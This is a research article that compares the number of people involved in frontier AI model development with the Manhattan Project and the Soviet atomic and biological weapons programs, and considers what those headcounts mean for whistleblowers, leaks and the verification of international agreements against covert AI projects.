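# How many people frontier AI takes compared with the Manhattan Project and Soviet weapons programs, and what that means for secrecy

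## Why does the number of people in a secret program matter?

A covert program is one whose existence or purpose a state hides from other states, often in breach of an agreement. The number of people involved matters for secrecy because anyone who knows about the program can expose it. The best-known covert programs made weapons. They include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, and the Soviet nuclear and biological weapons programs, and they employed tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of making them, seems to need far fewer, since the papers that describe a leading model usually credit hundreds.

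Researchers have begun to draft AI agreements that a state might want to cheat on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and ban some kinds of AI research. They expect every party to want assurance that no other party is running a secret project, and they assume that none will take a rival's word for it. They concede that the political will for such a deal does not yet exist. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) nevertheless examine, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, how far the two countries could cooperate on confirming that each keeps its AI commitments.

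A search for buildings may miss a secret AI program. The research group Epoch AI tried to catalog the world's frontier AI data centers, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), it located only 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in existence. Epoch was listing large, visible sites from public sources, so a government with satellites and spies would presumably find more, but most of the companies that own those chips were not trying to hide them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that nuclear inspections designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in each case someone discovered the weapons program, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a bomb.

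Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, compared 28 ways of checking that nobody is doing banned AI research and concluded that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. The ranking is an informal judgment of benefits and drawbacks, since nobody has yet had a covert AI project to test it on.

### What building a frontier model involves

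A frontier model starts with research. Staff test a change to the training method or the data on a small model and then on larger ones, because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. The early tests can use very little computing power. Scher cites an estimate by Peter Barnett that developers found around half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, which are standard high-end AI chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

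Together, the larger experiments cost more than the training run that produces the finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released.

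The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages that turn this research into a working model. Developers first collect and clean the training data, which can take a lot of human labor. In pre-training, the model then learns general patterns from that data. This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and machines do most of the work. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. This takes less computing than pre-training but a great deal of human labor, though developers now replace some of that labor with data that other models generate. A company then builds the model into a product, releases it and keeps it up to date.

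A covert program could skip much of the customer-related work. But having no customers might also be a disadvantage. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about hidden AI progress, includes the objection that powerful models may need to learn from interactions with customers, in which case a developer would have to give many outsiders access to up-to-date models.

A secret AI program would still need data centers and chips. It would need people to put up the buildings, connect the power, install the cooling, replace broken parts and make the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that published lists of a model's contributors probably leave out construction and maintenance crews, suppliers' employees and product staff, any of whom might notice certain violations. Concealment can bring in still more people. In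 the paper's example, a state that puts a data center underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and that company's employees then become possible sources of information too.

### The people in a program, and how they expose it

A program's *personnel footprint* is everyone whose work it needs, from its designers to its builders and suppliers. Suppose a state signs an agreement to halt large training runs but carries one out in a data center it has declared as a weather-forecasting site. The footprint includes the electrician who wires the halls and the salesman at the foreign firm that supplies the cooling pumps.

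The *informed group* is the smaller set of people in the program who know what it is for, such as the lead researcher who plans the training run and the minister who approved it. A state keeps this group small through *compartmentalization*, which means giving each worker only the information their task requires. For instance, it might tell the contractors who grade the model's chemistry answers that they are helping to build a tutor for schools.

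Compartmentalization has limits. An electrician who does not know about the training run still knows how much power the building draws, and he may know from an earlier job how much a weather center draws. In *Deep Secrecy*, a law-review article on how governments keep secrets, Pozen (2010) observes that people who each know only part of a secret can compare notes and make steadily better guesses about the rest.

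A *leak* is any release of secret information by an insider, deliberate or accidental. An engineer who explains to an old classmate over dinner why she can no longer publish has leaked, whether or not she meant to. More deliberate forms of exposure have their own names:

- A *whistleblower* discloses what they believe is wrongdoing to an authority or to the public. A researcher at the weather site who reports the training run to the agreement's inspectors is one.
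- *Defection* is an insider's move to a rival state, taking knowledge of the program along. The same researcher might instead fly to a conference abroad and never come home.
- An *insider spy* secretly passes information to another state while staying in the job, as a systems administrator would who copied the experiment logs for a foreign intelligence service every month.

Whistleblowing and defection overlap in practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a proposal to guarantee asylum to people who report violations. If a researcher accepted the offer, the state that took her in would see her as a whistleblower, but the state she left might well see her as a defector. Her intentions may matter less than what she could tell her hosts.

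People can also expose a secret program without meaning to. Baker, writing about nuclear treaties, lists "loose-lipped accomplices" alongside whistleblowers and spies as sources of information about secret violations. Baker and colleagues add that employees interviewed by inspectors might give a violation away because they lie badly.

### Exposed to whom, and how much

A program can stay hidden from the public while a rival state knows all about it. The Manhattan Project is the standard example. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding. They succeeded, but they failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, and Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did. If an American company trains a system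 that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, AI Futures Project expects the Chinese government to find out, whether or not the American public does.

A whistleblower who goes to the press informs foreign governments as well as the public, since those governments read newspapers. An insider spy informs only one government, which has good reason to stay quiet because acting on the information may reveal its source. A secret can be lost this way for years without the public, or even the state keeping it, finding out.

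The other parties to an AI agreement are the ones who most need to know about a violation. But a rival that knows about one still has to convince everybody else. Baker notes that satellite images can be ambiguous and that documents from a national intelligence agency might be fake, which is one reason some nuclear agreements let inspectors visit sites a country never declared.

The effect of a leak also depends on whether it reveals that a program exists or how its product works. Pozen's article describes this difference using terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is *deep* when outsiders have no idea that it exists, and *shallow* when they know that it exists but not what it contains. Pozen treats these as the ends of a scale. His example is a Central Intelligence Agency plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Outsiders won't look for the plot if they don't suspect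 it. But if the president announces that the prime minister must go "by any means necessary," thousands of people can start working out what he has in mind.

A covert AI program that breaks an agreement is meant to be a deep secret, and its existence is the most important fact about it for the other parties. Once they suspect it, they can demand inspections, watch particular researchers and trace chip purchases. The electrician at the weather site can raise that suspicion without understanding the code. The number of people that matters for keeping the program's existence secret is therefore everyone who works on it, including the large share who appear on no list of authors.

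The people who know enough to leak how the model works are usually its researchers. Denain and Wu reason that if most of the computing budget goes on finding out which ideas work, a competitor who learns the answers could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Their evidence for this is thin. If followers save on experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's.

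A program's existence and its contents can be hard to separate. Denain and Wu say that just knowing something is possible helps a follower, because it shows where to concentrate effort. The US government gave away more than that in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. The bomb's existence was already public. The report left out much of the technical detail, but Soviet engineers still found it a useful guide to which methods to try and what problems to expect.

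### Two opposing intuitions

Intuitively, a program with fewer people has fewer possible leakers. Pozen argues that each additional person who knows a secret might reveal it, on purpose or by accident, and also adds to the talk among insiders from which outsiders can pick things up. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument for checking compliance with an agreement through the workforce, since large groups struggle to collude without somebody disclosing something. They accept that a violator who used only a small, well-vetted and closely watched group might avoid detection. AI Futures Project expects secret AI work to need fewer people than recent secret technology projects such as Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, and expects companies to wall off the teams that know about their newest systems.

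A second intuition is that a small program can be harder to keep secret, because each person knows more. In AI, each person also has more places to go. Baker describes getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium as the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, with design and assembly relatively simple, so a rival that received a bomb designer still had to get the material. An AI researcher who moves to a country that already has plenty of chips may bring the main thing it lacks. Scher remarks that the secrets behind AI algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. The skills needed to advance the frontier are also rare, so employers and governments elsewhere have a reason to recruit the people who have them. A foreign intelligence service can also keep track of a few thousand people far more easily than a few hundred thousand.

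The kind of people who know a secret may matter as much as their number. In Pozen's example of an assassination plot, the secret is fairly safe among intelligence officers, who share a background and are used to concealing things. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome, because their job is to enforce the law and the plot breaks it. AI researchers come from a field where, as Scher notes, people sometimes work partly in public and share their code openly. A state could recruit researchers for their discretion, but it would have few candidates to choose from.

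The risk to a secret depends on how many people know it and how likely each of them is to give it away. If a state cuts the number of people who know to a tenth, but each one who remains becomes ten times as likely to talk, the risk stays roughly the same. The state may even be worse off if those who remain could explain to a rival how the whole program works.

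## How many people worked on the Manhattan Project and the Soviet weapons programs?

Writers on the Manhattan Project usually put its workforce at about 125,000, which is its peak employment, the most people at work at one time. In total, the project hired four or five times as many. Total hires matter more for secrecy because workers who quit after a couple of months still remember what they saw.

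### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge, commissioned a classified history of the project in late 1944, according to *Manhattan District History*, a page from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) used charts from its personnel volume to count the workforce. The project was still mostly discussion and plans in late 1942, but by June 1944 its contractors employed 125,310 people. By the end of 1946, they had made about 610,000 hires and recorded more than 560,000 departures.

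Wellerstein had to read the 610,000 off a bar chart, but the figure is reasonably consistent with the text of the personnel volume compiled by the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project. The figure implies that just under 50,000 people were still at work at the end of 1946, and the text gives about 41,000.

The gap between peak employment and total hires comes from turnover. In construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, 20% of the workforce left in an average month. The rate was 17% in construction at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, and 6.6% among the people who ran Oak Ridge's plants. At 20% a month, a contractor that keeps 1,000 jobs filled for a year has to replace 200 people every month, so it hires 3,400 in total, including the original 1,000. At 6.6%, it hires about 1,800.

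Most people left for ordinary reasons. Three quarters of those who left construction jobs at Hanford resigned, most often because of illness, and the contractors fired the rest, mostly for chronic absenteeism. Only 2% of those who resigned complained about wages, but earnings probably mattered more than that figure suggests. In August 1943 DuPont cut Hanford's construction week from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice, and turnover among electricians and steamfitters rose sharply. Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September. Turnover then fell and recruitment improved, which the Manhattan District's historians attributed to larger paychecks.

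Secrecy probably increased the number of people who worked at the sites, because workers who quit had to be replaced. An aircraft factory could show its workers how they were helping to win the war. The District could not tell its workers what their jobs were for, and its historians list this among the reasons it struggled to keep them.

#### How many by August 1945?

Wellerstein estimated that it took about 485,000 people to build the bomb, counting everyone hired through August 1945, when the United States used it. He had to estimate because the charts of total hires run to the end of 1946. He assumed that each month the contractors hired enough people to replace a fixed share of the workforce, plus enough to cover any growth. At a replacement rate of 17%, for example, a month that began with 100,000 workers and ended with 105,000 would have had 22,000 hires. A rate of about 17% best fit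 the known total of 610,000, so he used it to work out how many of those people were hired after August 1945 and left them out.

One of Wellerstein's readers, John Maurer, objected that turnover may have risen after the war. If so, the wartime rate was below 17% and the estimate is too high. Wellerstein agreed that the rate varied a lot, and said it reached about 42% in Oak Ridge construction in November 1945. But the workforce was shrinking by then and contractors did not need to replace everyone who left, so high turnover after the war does not necessarily mean many new hires. The estimate could be too high or too low, but hires up to August 1945 cannot have exceeded the 610,000 for the whole period.

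The hiring records probably also count some people twice, because new employers likely recorded workers who moved to them as new hires. District staff interviewed workers who were leaving, persuaded some to stay, and sent others to a different contractor or site. Many builders took jobs running the plants once construction was over. Wellerstein accepts that the hires may not all be separate individuals. His round figure of half a million people, or about one American in 250, is therefore probably a little high for the contractors' workforce.

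#### Builders, operators and Los Alamos

Construction employed about 90,000 people at its peak in April 1944, but only 46,726 by the end of that year. Plant operation and research peaked at 68,928 people in May 1945. The two peaks add up to far more than 125,310 because they happened at different times.

Wellerstein puts Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, at a couple of thousand people at most. His chart counts contractors' employees, though, and much of the Los Alamos staff was in uniform. The Manhattan District's history mentions an eventual allotment of 3,956 officers and enlisted personnel for the detachment there, but an allotment is a ceiling, so the actual number may have been lower. Even if the Army filled every place, Los Alamos would have accounted for about 5% of the project's peak employment.

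The contractor figures also leave out the more than 3,600 soldiers whom the District had picked for their scientific or technical skills and put to work across the project by the time of Hiroshima. The District's peak figure, which it rounds to 120,000, covers construction firms and the suppliers, plant operators and research bodies that worked for a fixed fee. It probably excludes workers at companies that sold the project parts, such as valves, at an agreed price, and the miners in the Belgian Congo who dug much of the uranium. More people worked on the project than any of these totals show, but nobody recorded how many more.

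The District treated the size of its workforce as a secret. A union that wanted to represent the plant workers normally needed a public hearing before the federal National Labor Relations Board, which would have disclosed the workers' names, job titles and number. The Army persuaded the board and the unions to put the hearings off, in one case after a White House meeting, and most of the sites were still closed to the unions in 1946.

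### The Soviet atomic project

The Soviet project began with very few people. The historian David Holloway estimates that it had about 1,000, or perhaps fewer, in early 1945 (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 2018). That May, its leaders asked for only 400 more people at the main laboratory.

The Soviet project grew much larger after Hiroshima. Stalin set up the First Chief Directorate to run it in August 1945, and six months later the agency had 17,500 people, according to *The Staffing Issue of the Soviet Atomic Project* (Melnikova, 2020). Communist Party committees around the country filled many of the posts using lists of the skills required. They knew so little about the project that they often had to ask Moscow where to send the people they had chosen.

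Wellerstein repeats an estimate that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people, without saying where it comes from. Holloway has a better source, a set of official figures from 1951 that show over 600,000 people involved in one way or another:

- about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany;
- more than 100,000 prospecting for uranium or mining it inside the Soviet Union;
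- more than 200,000 in construction;
- about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium works and similar sites.

Other work supports this. Melnikova, citing an earlier historian, puts the workforce of the ministry that took over the project in 1953 at about 600,000. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, reviewed a book by Arkadii Kruglov, who had worked in the industry for many years. Kruglov's figures for the separate sites add up to hundreds of thousands of people in the late 1940s, including the builders.

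Wellerstein compares the Soviet figure of 600,000 with his figure of 485,000 for the Manhattan Project and finds them fairly similar. This comparison makes the Soviet project look more efficient than it was. The 1951 Soviet figures appear to count people working at that time, so the comparable American figure is the peak of 125,310. By that measure, the Soviet project was almost five times as large.

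Mining accounts for much of the difference. The Soviet Union had hardly any developed uranium deposits in 1945 and had to find its own, while the United States could use ore mined by others in the Congo. Without miners and prospectors, the Soviet figure is about 300,000, still more than twice the American peak.

Total Soviet hires must have exceeded 600,000, but probably not by the American multiple of four or five, because far fewer Soviet workers were free to quit. Some people still avoided the project. Melnikova found that specialists who did not want to go lost their travel papers, used connections, or complained to Stalin or to Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who oversaw the work. Some who complained got their way without being punished.

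### Prisoners and soldiers in the Soviet project

The number of prisoners among the 600,000 is much less certain. The highest claim comes from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet-born scientist who wrote about the atomic industry. In The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, he put the number in the millions. He reasoned that the Soviet Union had lost 27 million people in the war and could not have found enough skilled builders for a dozen atomic towns, except among the citizens who came home from forced labor or captivity in Germany. His argument is about who was available and doesn't establish how many the project used. Millions of prisoners also would not fit into a workforce of 600,000 unless the camps replaced them several times over.

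A later article of his gives much smaller numbers. Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, lists prisoners site by site, mostly from archival sources:

- 20,376 at Chelyabinsk-40, the first plutonium site, at the end of 1947;
- more than 10,000 at Arzamas-16, the bomb design center, at the end of 1947;
- more than 18,000 at Sverdlovsk-44, a uranium enrichment plant, in 1950 and 1951;
- 27,314 at Krasnoyarsk-26, an underground plutonium site, at the start of 1953;
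- 7,210 in the uranium mines and mills of Central Asia in 1950, out of 18,000 workers there.

These add up to about 83,000. The sum combines figures from different years, so it is not the prison population at any one time, and it omits several camps. Medvedev also mentions nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war in the East European uranium mines in 1948, and more than 30,000 inmates in a group of camps in the Soviet Far East, although many of them were mining gold, coal or nickel. Adding these two groups gives about 163,000, a little over a quarter of the 1951 workforce.

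That fits with Melnikova's *Human Resources of the Soviet Atomic Project*, which rejects the claim in several publications that prisoners made up half of the project's people. She estimates that the whole atomic workforce was about 0.3% of the Soviet population in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and finds that the project gradually moved away from forced labor.

American intelligence seems to have overestimated the prisoner population of at least one Soviet site. Medvedev's newspaper article quotes documents that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) released in the 1970s, which put about 60,000 convicts at Chelyabinsk-40 in 1956, plus 25,000 captive soldiers who had fought on the German side. The total of 85,000 is about four times the number of prisoners in the archives for 1947. The camp lost about 3,000 prisoners during 1949, after the main construction was finished. It could have grown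 again by 1956, but given this decline, the CIA's figure deserves little weight.

Soldiers are even harder to count. The construction workforce at Chelyabinsk-40, including prisoners and military construction troops, reached 45,000 in 1948. If the camp still held around 20,000 prisoners, the other 25,000 or so were soldiers and free workers. The soldiers were not always much freer than the prisoners, since many had been prisoners of war in Germany and the Soviet authorities had not let them go home. When the work was done, the authorities sent some of these soldiers and some freed prisoners to remote mines in the Far East so that they could not talk. At the start of 1952, 10,348 people from the atomic sites and other secret installations were living there under guard. A count of the project's current workforce would leave them out because they no longer worked on the bomb, but the state clearly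 still considered them a risk.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the Soviet biological program ran from about 1928 to 1992, much longer than the early years of the atomic projects. It began with a small laboratory in Moscow and expanded greatly after 1972, when Soviet leaders decided to use genetic engineering to make better weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons that same year.

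The most detailed head count of the Soviet biological weapons program comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director for science at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organization that did much of the work. Jonathan Tucker reports Alibek's figures in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). About 70,000 scientists and technicians worked on biological weapons in all. Biopreparat employed about 40,000 people, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. The Defense Ministry had roughly 15,000 at its five institutes, and the Agriculture Ministry had about 10,000 working on weapons against crops and livestock. These three bodies come to about 65,000, which is the total if smaller contributors such as the Academy of Sciences and the Health Ministry are left out.

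Other totals are much lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in a network of 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, plus about 10,000 in Defense Ministry laboratories, for a total of 35,000 to 42,000. It also cites a separate estimate of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists, at 47 or more sites.

The second of those estimates looks very much like Alibek's number for Biopreparat alone, repeated as if it covered the whole country. The lower range may come from counting fewer sites, since Tucker describes nearly 50 institutes and production facilities outside the military.

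Because of Biopreparat's cover, its headcount depends on what counts as weapons work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its staff divided their efforts about equally between new weapons and cures or antidotes. Counting only the people who developed weapons might cut the total from 40,000 to about 20,000. The larger number is more relevant to secrecy, because someone developing a vaccine in the same building could still notice the weapons work.

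None of these totals comes from published personnel records like the Manhattan District's. Zilinskas writes that all the documents from the time remain classified and that what outsiders know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. Alibek was well placed to know the size of his own organization, but less so the Defense Ministry's. At least one of his figures also seems garbled. Tucker describes all 10,000 of the Agriculture Ministry's people as scientists, which would be more scientists than all of Biopreparat had. The number more likely includes technicians and other staff.

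Even the rough size of the program stayed hidden for years. A Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1989 described an effort ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated.

### The counts side by side

The table marks estimates with "est." The Soviet peaks are the highest figures in the sources above, and the true peaks may have been higher.

| Program | Years | Peak employment | Total hires | Scientists and engineers |
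|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | 125,310 contractor employees (June 1944) | About 485,000 to August 1945 (est.); about 610,000 to the end of 1946 (read from a chart) | Unknown; over 3,600 scientific and technical soldiers by August 1945 |
| Soviet atomic project | 1942 to the late 1950s; large-scale from August 1945 | Over 600,000 (1951), about half of them in uranium mining and prospecting | Unknown, but above 600,000 | Unknown; about 100,000 staff of all kinds in laboratories and plants (1951) |
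| Soviet biological program | About 1928–1992 | About 70,000 (est., Alibek); other totals run from 35,000 to 42,000 (est.) | Unknown | About 9,000 in Biopreparat (est.); unknown elsewhere |

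## How many people does a frontier AI program take, and which numbers can be compared?

Developers of frontier AI models usually credit between 170 and 1,250 people. The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 at its peak, which is hundreds of times more, mostly because the two counts cover different groups. The AI credits cover roughly the people who designed a model, whereas the Manhattan Project's total includes the crews who built Hanford and the workers who ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. If we count only designers in both cases, the gap shrinks to about ten to one, and for some models to almost nothing. An AI program still needs far fewer people who work only for it, which matters for secrecy.

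### Who gets credit for a model

Estimates of how many people a model takes usually rely on the list of names in the paper that describes it. Baker and colleagues counted the names for three models from 2023 and 2024, and Scher and colleagues counted them for several more from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek's lists extend the record to September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names 318 people, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published a few months later, names 591.

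| Model | Developer | Year | People credited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 287 (85 core) | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 2023–2024 | 1,254 (712 core) | Baker and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 529 (222 core) | Baker and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 199 | Scher and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 177 | Scher and colleagues |
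| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 168 | Scher and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 470 | Scher and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 2026 | 318 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 2026 | 591 | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

The Chinese lists from 2024 and 2025 all have fewer than 200 names, which might suggest that Chinese developers need fewer people. DeepSeek no longer fits that pattern, because its list nearly tripled in under two years.

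A longer list does not necessarily mean that a model took more work. V4.1-Flash has about a third as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the largest V4 model, yet DeepSeek credited nearly twice as many people for it. The length of the list probably depends more on how many people worked at the company at the time. Baker and colleagues also warn that developers do not define contributors consistently. About a fifth of the people on the V4.1-Flash list worked in business and compliance, and other developers may not credit such staff at all. On the same Llama 3 list, Baker and colleagues counted 529 names and Scher and colleagues counted 559, perhaps because Baker's team left out external collaborators.

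Besides construction crews and suppliers, the lists omit some people who worked closely with the models. In the GPT-4 paper, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, for designing and managing the infrastructure, so Azure's staff are probably not among the 287. In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) thank seven other teams at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, plus people "not explicitly listed." DeepSeek also asked outside partners to use its latest model in their daily work and send back records, some of which became training material for V4.1-Flash. A covert program could do without such partners, but its model might be worse.

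Data labelers, who write or grade examples for a model to learn from, appear on some lists. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) credits a data annotation group of at least 19 people. DeepSeek's two lists from 2026 have no such group, so the company has either moved its labelers under another heading or stopped crediting them. Labelers who work for outside contractors would not normally be listed.

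People who have left also complicate the count. DeepSeek marked ten people on the V4 list as having left the team. None of them is on the V4.1-Flash list, where DeepSeek marked nine other people as having left. At least 601 people therefore worked on at least one of the two models. A contributor list is closer to peak employment than to total hires, but it matches neither exactly.

Despite these faults, a contributor list is a fair guide to who knows about a program, at least if the program is run the way AI companies run theirs today. Almost everyone on the list must have known that the company was training a frontier model.

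### How many people have the skills?

A state that wanted to staff a secret program, or to watch for one, would also care how many people in the world could do the work. Scher and colleagues give a series of estimates, each for a wider group than the one before:

- hundreds of people who are critical to frontier AI development;
- about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies;
- about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences;
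- about a million employees of the companies that make AI hardware.

The estimate of hundreds rests mostly on a common belief in the field. The only figure behind it comes from David Luan, who ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab. He estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the huge computing budget a frontier model requires. Any single company employs only some of them, so if he is right, the irreplaceable people in one program might number in the dozens. But a program also needs many people who never control a budget that large.

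Scher and colleagues reached 5,000 by adding up six contributor lists, which gave 2,708 people, and then allowing for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish enough detail to count. The 5,000 figure is probably too low by now. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to the registration filing for its stock market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Many of those employees sell the product or handle contracts, so they would not belong in a count of technical staff. Scher, writing alone in 2026, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI.

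Anthropic's growth also shows that company size has become a poor guide to the size of the team behind a model. In 2023 the two were close. OpenAI had 375 employees that February, a month before it released GPT-4, and 770 later in the year (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*). GPT-4's 287 contributors would have been about three quarters of the February staff. Anthropic began that year with 85 people. A company of 5,300 could train a frontier model with a small part of its workforce, particularly now that software does so much of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees by August.

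The figure of a million hardware workers is a very loose upper limit. Scher and colleagues added up the entire staffs of ten companies, using figures from 2023 to 2025, and got 896,000. More than half work for Samsung (263,000) or Huawei (208,000), which also make phones and many other products. A narrower count might include only the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the memory maker SK Hynix and ASML, which builds the machines that print the chips. Those four employ about 211,000 people, and even they have many customers outside AI. Scher and colleagues think there may be only a few thousand crucial hardware researchers.

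### Comparing the same kinds of worker

The closest equivalent of GPT-4's 287 contributors is the staff of Los Alamos, who designed the bomb. They numbered roughly 2,000, or about 7 times as many. The ratio would be about 14 to 1 if the Army filled all 3,956 of the places it allotted there. For Gemini, with its 1,254 contributors, the ratio is between 2 and 3 to 1 at most. Anthropic now probably has more employees than Los Alamos did. When people say that frontier AI takes hundreds of people and a weapons program takes tens of thousands, they are usually thinking of the whole Manhattan Project, which peaked at 125,310 people, about 437 times GPT-4's count.

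It is just as easy to overstate the size of AI by counting everyone at the ten hardware companies. Together they employ about seven times as many people as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, which would make AI look like the larger undertaking. Including them all would be like adding every American steelworker to the Manhattan Project's total because Hanford used steel.

The gap in the number of designers is wider for the Soviet biological weapons program. Biopreparat had about 9,000 scientists and engineers, 15 times the number of people on DeepSeek's longest list. Its staff spent about half their effort on cures and antidotes, but even half of that number, 4,500, would be more than any AI developer has credited for a model. But the Soviet atomic project had only about 1,000 people across all jobs in early 1945, fewer than Google DeepMind credited for Gemini.

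The table below divides the atomic projects and a frontier AI program into the same roles. The historical figures are for people employed at the same time. The figures in the last column come from more than one AI program.

| Role | Manhattan Project | Soviet atomic project (1951) | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | About 2,000 at Los Alamos, possibly up to twice that | Unknown; part of the 100,000 in the row below | 168 to 1,254 credited per model |
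| Operators | 68,928 in plant operation and research (May 1945) | About 100,000 in laboratories and plants | Data center staff unknown; about 5,300 people of all kinds at Anthropic |
| Builders | About 90,000 (April 1944) | More than 200,000 | Data center construction unknown; possibly none if the program takes over an existing site |
| Suppliers | Unknown; includes miners in the Belgian Congo and makers of standard parts | More than 300,000 mining or prospecting for uranium | Chip making: 896,000 at ten companies, most of them probably working on other products |
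| Data labelers | Not needed | Not needed | Unknown; at least 19 credited by DeepSeek in 2025, plus any outside contractors |

The unknown headcounts are for the roles in which AI most resembles an ordinary industrial project. A data center needs electricians, pipefitters and concrete crews, as Hanford did, and a very large one probably needs thousands of them at once. Anyone who claims AI needs only hundreds of people is assuming that others have already done this construction work.

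The number of data labelers is also unknown, but a program may be able to do without most of them. DeepSeek put most of its effort in the later training of V4.1-Flash into automated pipelines. To make a programming exercise, for example, one AI agent designs the task, another sets up the software it needs, and several more attempt it. An inspector agent then looks for errors, and a repair agent fixes the exercise if it fails inspection. DeepSeek says such tasks traditionally took substantial manual effort to make.

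### People who work only for the program

The clearest remaining difference is in the number of people who work only for the program. All 125,310 of the Manhattan Project's contractor employees were working to make a bomb, whether or not they knew it. Leaving out construction workers, whose number is unknown for AI, the project had 68,928 people in plant operation and research. That is about 350 times the number of people credited for DeepSeek-V3 and 13 times Anthropic's entire staff. A secret AI program would probably need more people than DeepSeek credited but fewer than Anthropic employs, since it could do without a sales force.

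The Manhattan Project needed more people mainly because it had to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity, in plants that took large crews to run. In AI, chips do most of the equivalent work. AI companies' headcounts slightly understate the labor involved, because a company that rents computing power does not employ the people who keep the machines running. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times what it spent on its own staff, according to EconoTimes. Some of that money presumably paid technicians at other companies.

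A secret program would use only a small share of the chip industry's labor. If it had 100,000 chips, it would have about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist. Even if all 896,000 people at the ten hardware companies worked only on those 20.2 million chips, the program's share of their labor would be about 4,400 people. The true share must be much smaller, because the companies also do other work.

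The work of those 4,400 would also be spread across an entire industry rather than done by a distinct group working on the secret program. An engineer at a chip factory in Taiwan normally doesn't know which data center will receive a particular chip, and the factory would make the same chips if the program did not exist. So although the suppliers are part of the program's personnel footprint, most of them have nothing to leak.

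In the 1940s, large uranium and plutonium plants had almost no use except to make bombs. Most of the workers at Oak Ridge did not know what their plant was for, but a foreign physicist who learned that it was separating uranium could have worked it out immediately. Someone who learns today that a company has bought 10,000 AI chips can infer very little, because many companies buy them for ordinary reasons. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs were, because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centers are its only input that takes up much physical space.

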